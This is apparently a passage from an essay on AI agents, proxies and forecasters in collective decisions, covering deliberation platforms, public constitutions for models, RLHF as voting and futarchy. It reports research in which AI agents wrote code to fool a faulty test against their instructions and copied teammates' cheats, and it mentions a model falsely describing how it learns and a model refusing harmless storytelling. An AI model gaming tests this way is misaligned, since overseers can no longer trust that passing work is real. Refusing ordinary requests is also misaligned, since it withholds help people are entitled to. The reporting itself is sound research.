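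The agent first interviews its user and keeps notes about them. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient, and writes a short opinion in the user's name. Users can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them on that topic.

In the aggregation stage, agents can read all the opinions, propose statements for the group to adopt, and rank the proposals. The platform picks the winner using the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. When a new statement arrives, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents return, so a ballot may include positions its agent didn't choose.

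Users can edit their agent's notes, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows them which of the agent's recent actions a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

The designers scored the opinions within each deliberation for similarity, with higher scores for texts closer in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, and those that followed a topic interview averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview opened with the same four words. Agents that users hosted elsewhere, presumably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so using different models did not make the opinions more varied. Longer notes about the user did not make them more varied either.

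The most likely explanation is that agents fill gaps in their notes with what language models generally say about a subject. The figures are only suggestive, since just 33 opinions followed a topic interview and the users who did one may hold more distinctive views. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users really agree. But if agents do fill gaps this way, a deliberation among 54 of them may contain far fewer than 54 points of view.

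The designers also compared ten ways of producing the final statement. Two language models judged whether each agent's user would prefer each statement to a plain summary of the majority position, and how actionable the statement was.

| How the statement came about | Preferred to the plain summary (GPT judge, Claude judge) | Ready to act on, 1 to 5 (GPT judge, Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents propose and rank statements | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
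| One model writes it, with instructions to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Statements that the agents proposed and ranked were more representative but vaguer. This makes sense because a text that specifies who must do what by when gives people more to reject. The size of the trade-off is uncertain because the judges disagreed widely about whether the specific statement represented people better or worse than the plain summary, they covered only ten deliberations, and no users gave ratings.

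Users could correct all this, but of the 91 whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform's own software, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked, and the platform has no way to distinguish the two. It also can't distinguish edits that fix an agent's mistake from edits that reflect a change of mind. Correcting an agent's notes affects only what it writes afterward, so users have to find and change earlier contributions themselves. The more an agent has contributed, the more this takes up the time it was supposed to save.

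### What people tell their representatives

Some users may have good reasons to leave their agents poorly informed. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* models two people, Alice and Bob, whose agents make a joint decision by averaging two positions on a line. The AI system's guess about a typical person's position is 0. In the simplest version, someone who reveals a share α of their views gets an agent that takes α times their true position. Each person loses the square of the distance between their own position and the decision. They also lose −ln(1 − α) in effort and privacy by revealing a share α. This second loss grows without limit as α approaches 1, so nobody reveals everything.

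Suppose Alice is at 3 and Bob is at −3. By symmetry, both reveal the same share, α, and the decision is 0. Alice stops when the benefit of revealing a little more equals the drawback. Here, 3 × (3 − 0) = 1/(1 − α), so α = 8/9, or about 89%.

If Bob also wants 3, the decision becomes 3α and the condition becomes 3 × (3 − 3α) = 1/(1 − α), which gives α = 2/3 and a decision of 2. Each leaves some of the explaining to the other. If they could agree to minimise their combined losses, each would reveal about 76% and the decision would be about 2.3.

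In this model, two people who disagree get the exact compromise, but two who agree with each other and differ from the typical person get something neither wants. The same problem affects a minority whose members share an unusual view. The model has only two people and one dimension, but people will probably be more tempted to let others do the explaining as the group gets larger.

Alice and Bob can stay silent in this model but cannot lie. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) examines when users gain by lying to their own agents. The most a user can gain is exactly the difference in value, to that user, between the best action that any report could lead the agent to take and the action it takes after an honest report. Honesty is therefore optimal only if the agent already responds to an honest report with the best of those actions for its user.

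When an agent bids whatever its user says an item is worth, the payment rule determines whether the user should report that value honestly. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the user, and the one rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the winner pays the rival's bid, the user does best by reporting 100. If the winner pays their own bid, reporting 100 earns nothing, because the user pays 100 for something worth 100. Reporting 50 wins half the time at a profit of 50, for an average gain of 25.

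Averaging encourages the same sort of lie. If Bob's agent reports −3 and Alice's agent repeats whatever she tells it, Alice can get the decision she wants, 3, by claiming to be at 9, since (9 − 3)/2 = 3. An agent designed to get her the decision she wants would exaggerate for her, so she could be honest with it. The group would be no better off, because the average would still include a false position.

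Voting raises the same problem, because a voter can sometimes get a better result by casting a false ballot, as in the earlier Borda count example. If that voter's agent votes as instructed, the voter has a reason to mislead it. An agent that is loyal and knows the other ballots will cast the false ballot without being told to.

Banning agents from casting false ballots would not remove the incentive. Dube proves that no restriction on an agent can do all of the following at once:

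- stop the agent from taking the best available action for an honest user
- leave that action within reach of some other report
- keep honesty the best policy.

If the best bid is half of an item's value and a rule caps bids at 40% of the reported value, users will overstate the value by a quarter so that the cap allows the best bid. When Dube imposed a cap on language models from five providers, inflating the reported value helped the user with every one. A ban on AI systems casting false ballots might still be worthwhile, because it would leave the lying to people, who rarely know enough about the other ballots to do it well.

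### Agents that copy one another

AI representatives that read one another's work may also copy one another's behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Only code written to fool the test could pass it, and the instructions forbade this. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% when they worked in teams and saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

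Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule.

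None of these agents represented a person, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Exaggerating a user's opinion also differs from fooling a software test. But a cheat in the shared record showed other agents that the trick worked and, if it was marked accepted, that they could get away with it. Agents that can see which statements win a deliberation would learn something similar about exaggeration. Testing agents one at a time would miss the problem, since most of the models that copied cheats rarely cheated alone.

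As a partial remedy, a platform could hide each agent's ranking until all the rankings are in, much like a secret ballot. Agents that write proposals together still have to read one another's texts, so those texts would need warnings or human checks.

### Whether a prediction can replace a judgment

Supporters of personal AI representatives compare them with the current system. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, points out that citizens vote once every few years and leave everything else to politicians who may not share their views. Lavi proposes giving each citizen an AI delegate that votes on every law. Citizens would decide how much freedom their delegate has and could step in on any question.

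AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, says that if AI proxies voted for people, a ballot could contain hundreds of questions with more than two answers each. A proxy would ask its owner only when it could not infer the answer from their past behaviour. People with little time or money vote less often, so equal access to proxies could make political influence more equal. Proxies might also speak for children, animals and future generations, though none of these could correct a proxy that misrepresented them.

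Lavi acknowledges the obstacle that politicians would have to build a system that takes away their own power, and calls this almost paradoxical. Lavi's answer on privacy is less convincing. It suggests that people care less about political anonymity than they used to, and may not need it once power is spread among all citizens. But a secret ballot also protects voters from pressure by employers and relatives, and prevents them from proving to a buyer how they voted. A digital twin could weaken these protections because it is a stored record of how its owner would vote on almost anything.

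A deeper objection would remain even if the predictions were perfect. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, describes a view common among democratic theorists, that people develop and test their preferences by exchanging reasons in public. Before that exchange, a person may have no settled preference for a twin to predict. Lechterman also considers the argument that democracy lets people see their society as something they have made. They might not see laws passed by software that way, even if the laws suited them perfectly. The AI Frontiers article, though enthusiastic about AI proxies, also raises the concern that citizens who leave politics to them could lose the ability to do it themselves.

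Hidalgo replies that the twins' votes could start conversations rather than replace them. For example, a newspaper might publish how a "congress of avatars" would vote on gun laws, and readers could argue about it. If 30% of twins favoured a bill, 25% opposed it and the rest abstained, its authors would have to rewrite it until it had enough support. This is a good defence of unofficial trials but a weaker one of binding votes, because people have less reason to discuss a bill once the twins have decided on it.

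A twin could also take part in deliberation, as the agents on Habermolt do to some extent. Its designers would then have to decide whether an argument can change its position. If the position is fixed, the twin can only report what its owner thought at the last interview. Letting arguments change it requires predicting how the owner would have reacted to an argument they never heard, and the change may reflect the model's response to the argument rather than the owner's.

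The objection is weaker when the twin does not replace any discussion, and most citizens never discuss most bills. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes using AI representatives for votes at company meetings, which most small investors ignore. An investor whose representative votes on an auditor's appointment gives up very little. The objection is stronger for questions that people do argue about, such as the voting age. In the British experiments with the Habermas Machine, some participants changed sides after considering what others in their group thought. A twin built from their earlier opinions would have voted the other way.

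## Members of the public writing the rules for an AI model

An AI system that drafts, scores or votes brings values to the decision, and those values come largely from its training. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let about a thousand Americans propose and vote on the principles for an experimental model. Until then, Anthropic's employees had chosen such principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, its first account of the experiment, the company conceded that this practice gave developers an outsized role.

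The experiment used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Those choices then guide the final model's training. Anthropic calls the list of principles a constitution. Developers can replace the list without changing the rest of the training, which makes it a convenient place for public input.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

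*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in full. Anthropic ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops methods for public input into AI. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools could not match by race.

Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In a pilot without this filter, participants submitted a lot of meaningless text. The researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than reading about AI and discussing it, so the sample probably left out many people who have little interest in AI but are still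 affected by it.

The participants voted on Polis, an open-source website that governments and others have used to find out what large groups think. Polis users vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. In this project, participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training could not fulfil, which left 275 statements.

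Polis also sorts participants into groups by how they vote, and in this case it found two. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If everyone in one group agrees but only 72% of the other does, the score is 0.72, even though overall support is still 86% when the groups are the same size. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would get in.

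This rule lets a minority block a statement that the majority likes, but not add one that only the minority likes. Under a proportional rule, like those used to choose slates of statements, 100 like-minded people out of 1,000 could choose about seven of 75 principles. The constitution might then contain principles that contradict one another, and someone would have to decide how the model should weigh them.

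The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and accepted public statements from the top of the list until those also contained 95, because they feared that a constitution of a very different length would disrupt the training. They merged similar statements and reworded the results as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution.

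### What the public wanted

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Unlike the company's version, it had no rule against giving medical advice.

Some of the overlap came from the researchers, who started the vote with 21 statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think these are unlikely to have made a material difference, but nine of the 21 reappear almost word for word in the public's principles, and five of those nine derive from the company's text. Participants endorsed all nine, so they belong there, but they are weak evidence that the public would have come up with the same rules unprompted.

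Another of the borrowed statements, that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives, was not included in the final list, whereas the company's constitution has several principles on this. American participants have little reason to care about such a rule, and the people it would protect had no vote.

Overall agreement was high, partly because most people endorse principles such as honesty and kindness. Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements that were left out because the groups disagreed. One put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The researchers had written both. Leaving them out did not settle the conflict, since a model that advises on vaccination or taxes still has to lean one way or refuse to answer. The researchers left trade-offs between principles to the model.

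### How the resulting model behaved

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, age and race. Paid raters found no clear difference in helpfulness but judged the company's version slightly more harmless. The gap was 22 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, meaning that raters would prefer the company's version in about 53% of comparisons. Anthropic first reported no significant difference in harmlessness, but the later paper describes the difference as barely significant.

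The effects of the principles are clearer in individual answers. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the other model declined to take a view. But the public's model refused to tell a scary story, consistent with a principle favouring the "least scary" response. Asked whether it could learn new things, it falsely replied that it was designed to learn continuously, probably because of a principle favouring responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". Voters may well have meant that developers should correct the model's errors, and nobody had shown them examples of how a principle would affect its answers.

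Technical choices outside the constitution also strongly influenced the models' behaviour. The first versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for harmful remarks they had never made. Anthropic fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness, a change that participants did not vote on. Anthropic reported that the weighting mattered far more than it had expected.

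### The voting rule inside ordinary training

Developers were already combining many people's preferences before this experiment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A reward model learns to give each answer a score, u, so that the predicted probability of someone preferring answer a to answer b is

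e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. The formula assumes one underlying scale of quality plus some noise. When raters really disagree, the reward model merges their views into one ranking using a rule that nobody has openly chosen.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the rule is the Borda count when comparisons are unlimited, every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, the reward model can give any answer any score, and training includes a small penalty on extreme scores. Ignoring that penalty, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by actual wins, as the Borda count does.

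Suppose three raters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

B wins, although a majority of raters put A first. The best-fitting scores imply that 58% of people would prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Without C, A beats B by three to two. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether C is an option, which violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem.

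In this example, every rater places C directly below B, so C could be a slightly worse copy of B. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that chatbots often produce near-identical answers and that the Borda count handles them badly. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, would choose A with or without C.

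Raters can also manipulate the result, as voters can in a Borda election. Here A would win if two of its three supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B. Paid raters usually have little reason to do this, but a campaign group invited to rate answers about its own cause might.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Suppose that information about a grant for poor students is worth 20 points to each of two poor applicants and annoys each of eight richer applicants by one point. Including it gives a net gain of 32 points, but eight of the ten raters prefer an answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

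As a partial remedy, they trained reward models to give each answer a range of scores, which widens when raters disagree. They tested this on data in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. Judging answers by the bottom of their range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

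Real training only approximates a Borda count, because data is limited and developers do not choose pairs of answers evenly. This makes the actual rule harder to state and harder for anyone outside the company to dispute.

### Four choices to make openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to make these decisions deliberately. They discuss four questions in particular:

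- Who is asked? Developers have often recruited raters through crowdwork sites. They could instead draw a representative sample, as citizens' assemblies do, or let the people affected elect representatives.
- What are they asked about? People could judge single answers, whole conversations or general principles.
- What form does their input take? It should be natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable in training. Free text meets the first two conditions but is harder to use than a ranking.
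- Which rule combines the input? A jury could rank several answers to the same question, and a published voting rule could turn those rankings into one before the reward model sees them.

The rule for combining people's judgments can decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each pick a different winner. Some rules are also easier to manipulate than others. Averaging rewards exaggeration, as it did for Alice and Bob, but taking the median does not. If three people honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, the first person can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, while the median stays at 6.

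Bachmann and colleagues would give people a say throughout an AI system's development. They suggest, for example, that people could set the maximum level of bias at which a developer may release the system. They treat choosing a constitution as an election with several winners, and note that the 2023 process offered no formal guarantee that the winners would represent the voters fairly. They leave open who counts as a stakeholder and how much weight each should have, which is a serious gap because those choices could decide the outcome before anyone votes.

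Where people largely agree, as they did in 2023, most reasonable voting rules will give similar results, so the developers' choice of participants and questions matters more. The choice of voting rule matters most for divisive questions, such as how a chatbot should discuss politics.

### What companies have done since

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an international consultation on the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to prompts on sensitive subjects without reading the Model Spec. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches participants'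 views, because the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences.

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly with the help of AI. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. In March 2026 it wrote in *our approach to the model spec* that it was still investing in this kind of public input.

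### How much power the public received

The obvious objection to these consultations is that they bind nobody. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale called the Democracy Levels for judging how much power an organisation has handed over:

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone |
| L1 | Informs a decision that the organisation makes |
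| L2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the organisation changes or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under agreed conditions |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues say the 2023 experiment was "arguably" at L1. Anthropic used one of the public's principles to train a model that it released, but had not promised to use any of them. The experiment would have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the statements, and L3 if it had also promised to adopt the result. OpenAI's consultation also fits L1, because OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions.

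The objection is correct about power, but that doesn't mean the results should have been binding. Ovadya and colleagues warn that handing power to a poorly designed process can lock in bad decisions. The 2023 results support this warning, because a binding constitution would have committed Anthropic to a model that refused to tell scary stories and gave a false account of how it learns. Participants had no chance to discuss the statements or to see their effects and reconsider.

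L2 seems a reasonable next step. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that participants could not see, such as mass manipulation, which is a fair reason to keep a veto. But a company can list such reasons beforehand and cite them to explain each veto. Participants could then tell whether the company rejected their proposal because it posed a real danger or because it was inconvenient.

A high level does not by itself make a process democratic. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions for Facebook's owner, Meta, makes binding rulings on individual posts. Ovadya and colleagues rate these rulings as L4, but the board was not designed to represent the public. The level also does not measure how important the decisions are. A company could let the public make binding rules about its chatbot's manners and still decide alone whether to release a dangerous model.

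## Voting on goals while markets and machines forecast the results

The Americans who voted on principles for Anthropic's experimental model expressed what they wanted, but they also had to guess how each principle would work in practice. The economist Robin Hanson would give these two tasks to different people. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), he proposes futarchy, a form of government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and speculators bet on how policies would affect it. A proposal becomes law when betting prices clearly indicate that welfare would be higher with it than without it.

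Hanson assumes that democracies fail largely because they don't use information that somebody already has, that speculative markets gather such information better than other institutions, and that anyone can tell afterwards whether a nation has done well. The evidence for the second assumption is decent. Hanson reports that betting markets were more accurate than national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections, and more accurate than Hewlett-Packard's own forecasts of printer sales in six of eight. But nobody was using those prices to decide the outcomes they forecast.

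### Bets that count only if a policy passes

Suppose the representatives have chosen a welfare index that runs from 0 to 100, and they care about its value in five years. A decision could then go as follows:

1. Someone proposes a policy, and an exchange opens two markets in a contract that pays $1 per index point in five years. Trades in the first market count only if the policy passes, and trades in the second count only if it fails.
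2. A trader who expects the index to reach 75 under the policy sees the first contract selling for $70 and buys one. The exchange holds the buyer's $70 and another $30 from the seller, enough to cover the highest possible payout.
3. At a fixed time, the government compares the prices. If the first contract costs $72 and the second $68, the policy becomes law.
4. The exchange cancels all trades in the second market and refunds the money.
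5. Five years later, the index stands at 78. The buyer gets $78, a profit of $8, and the seller loses $8.

Buyers in the first market get a refund if the policy doesn't pass, so they can ignore that possibility when deciding what to pay. The price is therefore an estimate of welfare if the policy passes. Hanson's *Policy Markets* describes a version that is easier to administer, in which people trade assets that have value only under a stated condition, so the exchange doesn't have to cancel any trades.

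Hanson leaves open what counts as a "clear" difference but gives an example in which the gap between the two prices would have to be at least twice the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers, in each of two consecutive weeks. In the same example, anyone could propose a policy for a $100,000 fee, and the government would pay back ten times that amount if the policy passed.

### A job for AI forecasters

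Hanson wrote long before AI systems could forecast politics competently, but his scheme suits them because nobody has to decide in advance who the experts are. His short manifesto, *Futarchy*, warns that experts put in charge might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. In a market, traders who know too little, whether people or programs, lose their money and therefore their influence. This partly answers Estlund's objection that nobody can establish who judges best.

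The forecaster's own goals also matter less than a machine's would if it could vote. Someone who dislikes a policy still makes money by pricing it correctly, and so does the owner of a trading program. Software could study hundreds of minor proposals that few people would bother to read.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly tests AI forecasting programs, or bots, against its best human forecasters. In spring 2026, ten of these professionals answered 99 of the questions given to the bots. Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of the ten bots that had done best on other questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gave the results in September, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gave those for the summer in December. In the table, zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

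| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals did a little better than the team scores suggest. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

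Adding more bots to the team made its forecasts worse. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 in the summer, compared with −0.26 for the best ten. A betting market might avoid this, because bots that keep losing money would have less and less to bet.

Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to go public by March. They resolved within months, so bot makers could learn from their mistakes. A question about national welfare in five years gives much slower feedback, and no one can score a forecast of what a rejected policy would have done.

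It is also unclear how much the bots would add to a market that already has good traders. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had likely matched elite human forecasters. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) objected that the benchmark gave forecasters the current market price on its market questions, and that none of the 527 tested by 11 August had reliably beaten that price, and neither had the elite humans. A bot that mostly repeats the price adds little new information to a market, even if it scores well.

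### What MetaDAO's traders decided

The best-known working futarchy is MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain that also runs decision markets for other crypto projects. It measures welfare by the price of its own token. Traders buy and sell the token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market, and a proposal passes if the average pass price over a set period is high enough above the fail price. Alea Research points out that this is only the "bet on beliefs" half of Hanson's plan. Nobody votes on values, because token holders presumably all want a higher price.

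According to Delphi Digital, MetaDAO puts every major decision to a market, including whether to build a new product and whether to destroy ("burn") 99% of its treasury. A proposal to release the product Futard.io drew record trading at the time. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* says that the organisation fought off several hostile proposals among its first 15. At least a dozen teams had used its markets when Blockworks published *Understanding futarchy on Solana*.

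The amounts traded were small. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 10,318 trades across all the platform's markets after its second version launched in May 2024, averaging $219 and totaling $2.26 million. The average vote at two large crypto projects, Aave and Uniswap, carried tokens worth more than $450,000. That comparison makes ordinary voting look stronger than it is, since voters keep their tokens while traders can lose their money. Even so, few people took part in the markets. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* puts trading on proposals at $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and $3.6 million in the fourth.

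Several client projects kept ordinary token voting alongside the markets. One of MetaDAO's founders told Blockworks that they had not foreseen "just how much friction" there is in learning how futarchy works.

The token price is also a doubtful measure of success. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* attributes a rally in 2026 more to new exchange listings than to MetaDAO's income. Traders who expect a listing to raise the price have an incentive to bet in its favor, even if it does nothing for the business. That may be fine for holders who plan to sell, but it would be a bad way for a country to choose its policies.

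### When the price is right and the advice is wrong

The main objection to futarchy would apply even if every trader were perfectly rational. Suppose a policy lowers welfare by 10 points whatever happens. Without it, welfare is 100 in good times and 60 in bad times. Officials, unlike traders, know which is coming, and they adopt the policy only in good times.

A contract that counts only if the policy passes is then worth 90, because it pays out only in good times. A contract that counts only if the policy fails is worth 60. Both prices are correct, but together they make a harmful policy look 30 points better than rejecting it. That gap is the sum of the policy's effect, −10, and the 40-point difference between good and bad times.

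The error can also go the other way and make a useful policy look harmful. If a bank rescue adds 10 points but governments attempt one only in bad times, the prices could be 70 with the rescue and 100 without it.

Hanson accepts that this can happen but thinks it is avoidable. In his blog post *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that the two kinds of estimate differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices lack. He proposes letting the prices decide or letting informed officials trade. If good and bad times are equally likely and nobody knows more than that, the contracts are worth 70 with the policy and 80 without it. If officials' trades reveal that times are good, they are worth 90 with it and 100 without. In both cases the contracts are worth 10 less with the policy, so it is correctly rejected.

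The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight replies in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that letting prices decide is not enough, because traders may expect to learn more before the market closes. Dynomight imagines two coins, A and B. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads; otherwise, it always lands tails. The coin whose contract costs more is flipped. That contract pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and buyers of the other contract get their money back.

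In one version, each day brings a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that everyone learns what coin B is. Someone who buys B early has a kind of insurance. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, A gets flipped and the buyer gets a refund. Let U be the price at which buying B breaks even. Closing and revealing are equally likely to come first, so

U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41U),

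which gives U ≈ 0.74. Traders should pay 74 cents for B and 60 cents for A. If the market closes before the reveal, the worse coin gets flipped.

Bolton Bailey tried a simpler version with real traders, in which everyone learned the truth about B a day before closing. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A before the truth came out, but the closing prices were right. Hanson concludes that the problem arises when information arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. The solution is to decide immediately after measuring the price, and to include "wait" as an option if the right moment is uncertain.

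This seems right for coins, where everyone learns the secret at once. In politics, information is scattered, and each trader may suspect that a policy's approval will reveal something others know about the economy. Hanson has charted many possible relationships between the outcomes of two choices and finds that the bias rarely reverses the advice. But governments choose rescues and spending programmes partly because of the state of the economy, so the relationships that do reverse it may be common in practice.

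Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts cannot fix the problem in general. Two traders may agree about what will happen if a bet goes ahead but disagree about what would have happened in the cases where it is cancelled. Any payout rule that refunds cancelled bets gives both traders the same expected return, so they should offer the same price even though they disagree about the decision's effect.

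### Choosing at random some of the time

Randomising adoption removes the correlation between adopting a policy and good or bad times. In Hanson's early version, the government rolls two dice before each decision. If both show a one, a coin flip decides whether to adopt the policy, and the bets count only in that case. In the example with equally likely good and bad times, the prices would be 70 with the policy and 80 without it, which correctly shows a loss of 10.

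The method has two drawbacks. The government adopts the harmful policy at random once in every 72 decisions, and traders have little reason to correct a wrong price. Suppose the contract without the policy sells for $75 and is worth $80. A buyer makes the $5 only once in 72 times, or 7 cents on average. At 4% interest, $75 earns that much within nine days, so if the market stays open longer, traders do better to leave their money in the bank. Organisers could solve the second problem by running many such markets, announcing that only one of them will count, and letting traders stake the same money in all of them.

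Hanson's less drastic proposal is to reject at random about 5% of the policies that would otherwise pass. In the example, this barely helps if random and ordinary rejections count equally. Most rejections still happen in bad times, so the price without the policy rises only from 60 to about 62. A reader of *Decision Selection Bias* suggested making the bets depend on the random choice. If the contract without the policy counted only after a random rejection, it would be worth 100, and comparing that with the price of 90 with the policy would show that the policy does harm.

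Governments could also skip the bets and ask an AI system what a policy would cause. That avoids the refund problem, but nobody could check the answer directly, because nobody can observe the same country both with and without the policy. An AI system that learned from past policies might also repeat the original mistake, because governments adopted many of those policies only in certain circumstances.

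### Traders who profit from the policy itself

A company that would gain from a policy could buy contracts to push up the policy's price. Hanson replies that other traders will sell to anyone they know is buying for reasons other than information. If they can't tell how strong the motive is, they will sometimes sell too little and sometimes too much, so the manipulator makes prices noisier but doesn't bias them on average. The chance to profit from that noise also attracts better-informed traders. Hanson cites laboratory experiments in which manipulators did not make prices less accurate, and adds that a government could limit how much each person may bet.

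*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* shows how this defence could fail in a system like MetaDAO's. Suppose someone asks for $1 million from the treasury for useless consulting. The token would be worth $0.98 if the request passed and $1.00 if it failed, and the request passes only if the pass price reaches $1.02. The proposer keeps the price there by buying every token that others offer to sell, losing four cents on each. If others sell 10 million tokens, this costs $400,000, and the proposer still gains $600,000. The scheme loses money only if others sell more than 25 million. If the proposal fails, the proposer gets the trading money back through the same refund that makes conditional bets possible.

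One reader replied that holders would be far more willing to sell than the example assumes, because a treasury that pays for useless work once will probably do so again. The reader had seen a developer ask another crypto organisation for an overpaid job, and would have valued that organisation's token 5% to 10% lower if the request had passed, although the cost was only 1% or 2%. Such selling helps more when the abuse is obvious than when a proposal is vague enough that it might be good.

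Threats can also succeed when prices are accurate. Suppose a firm asks for a $500,000 grant in return for services worth $100,000 and threatens to withdraw support if it is refused. If the threat lowers the fail price from $1.00 to $0.965, the grant passes because its fair pass price, $0.99, is higher. The traders are right that paying is better than letting the firm carry out its threat, but a government known never to pay would not have received the threat. The proposed defence is a reviewer who rejects abusive proposals before trading starts. That reviewer would have the drafter's old power to decide which options people can choose between.

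AI traders could strengthen Hanson's defence by examining every proposal, if their owners give them enough money to bet. But if most of them run on a few similar models, their errors will be correlated, and a proposal worded to fool one trader may also fool many others.

### Putting public values into one index

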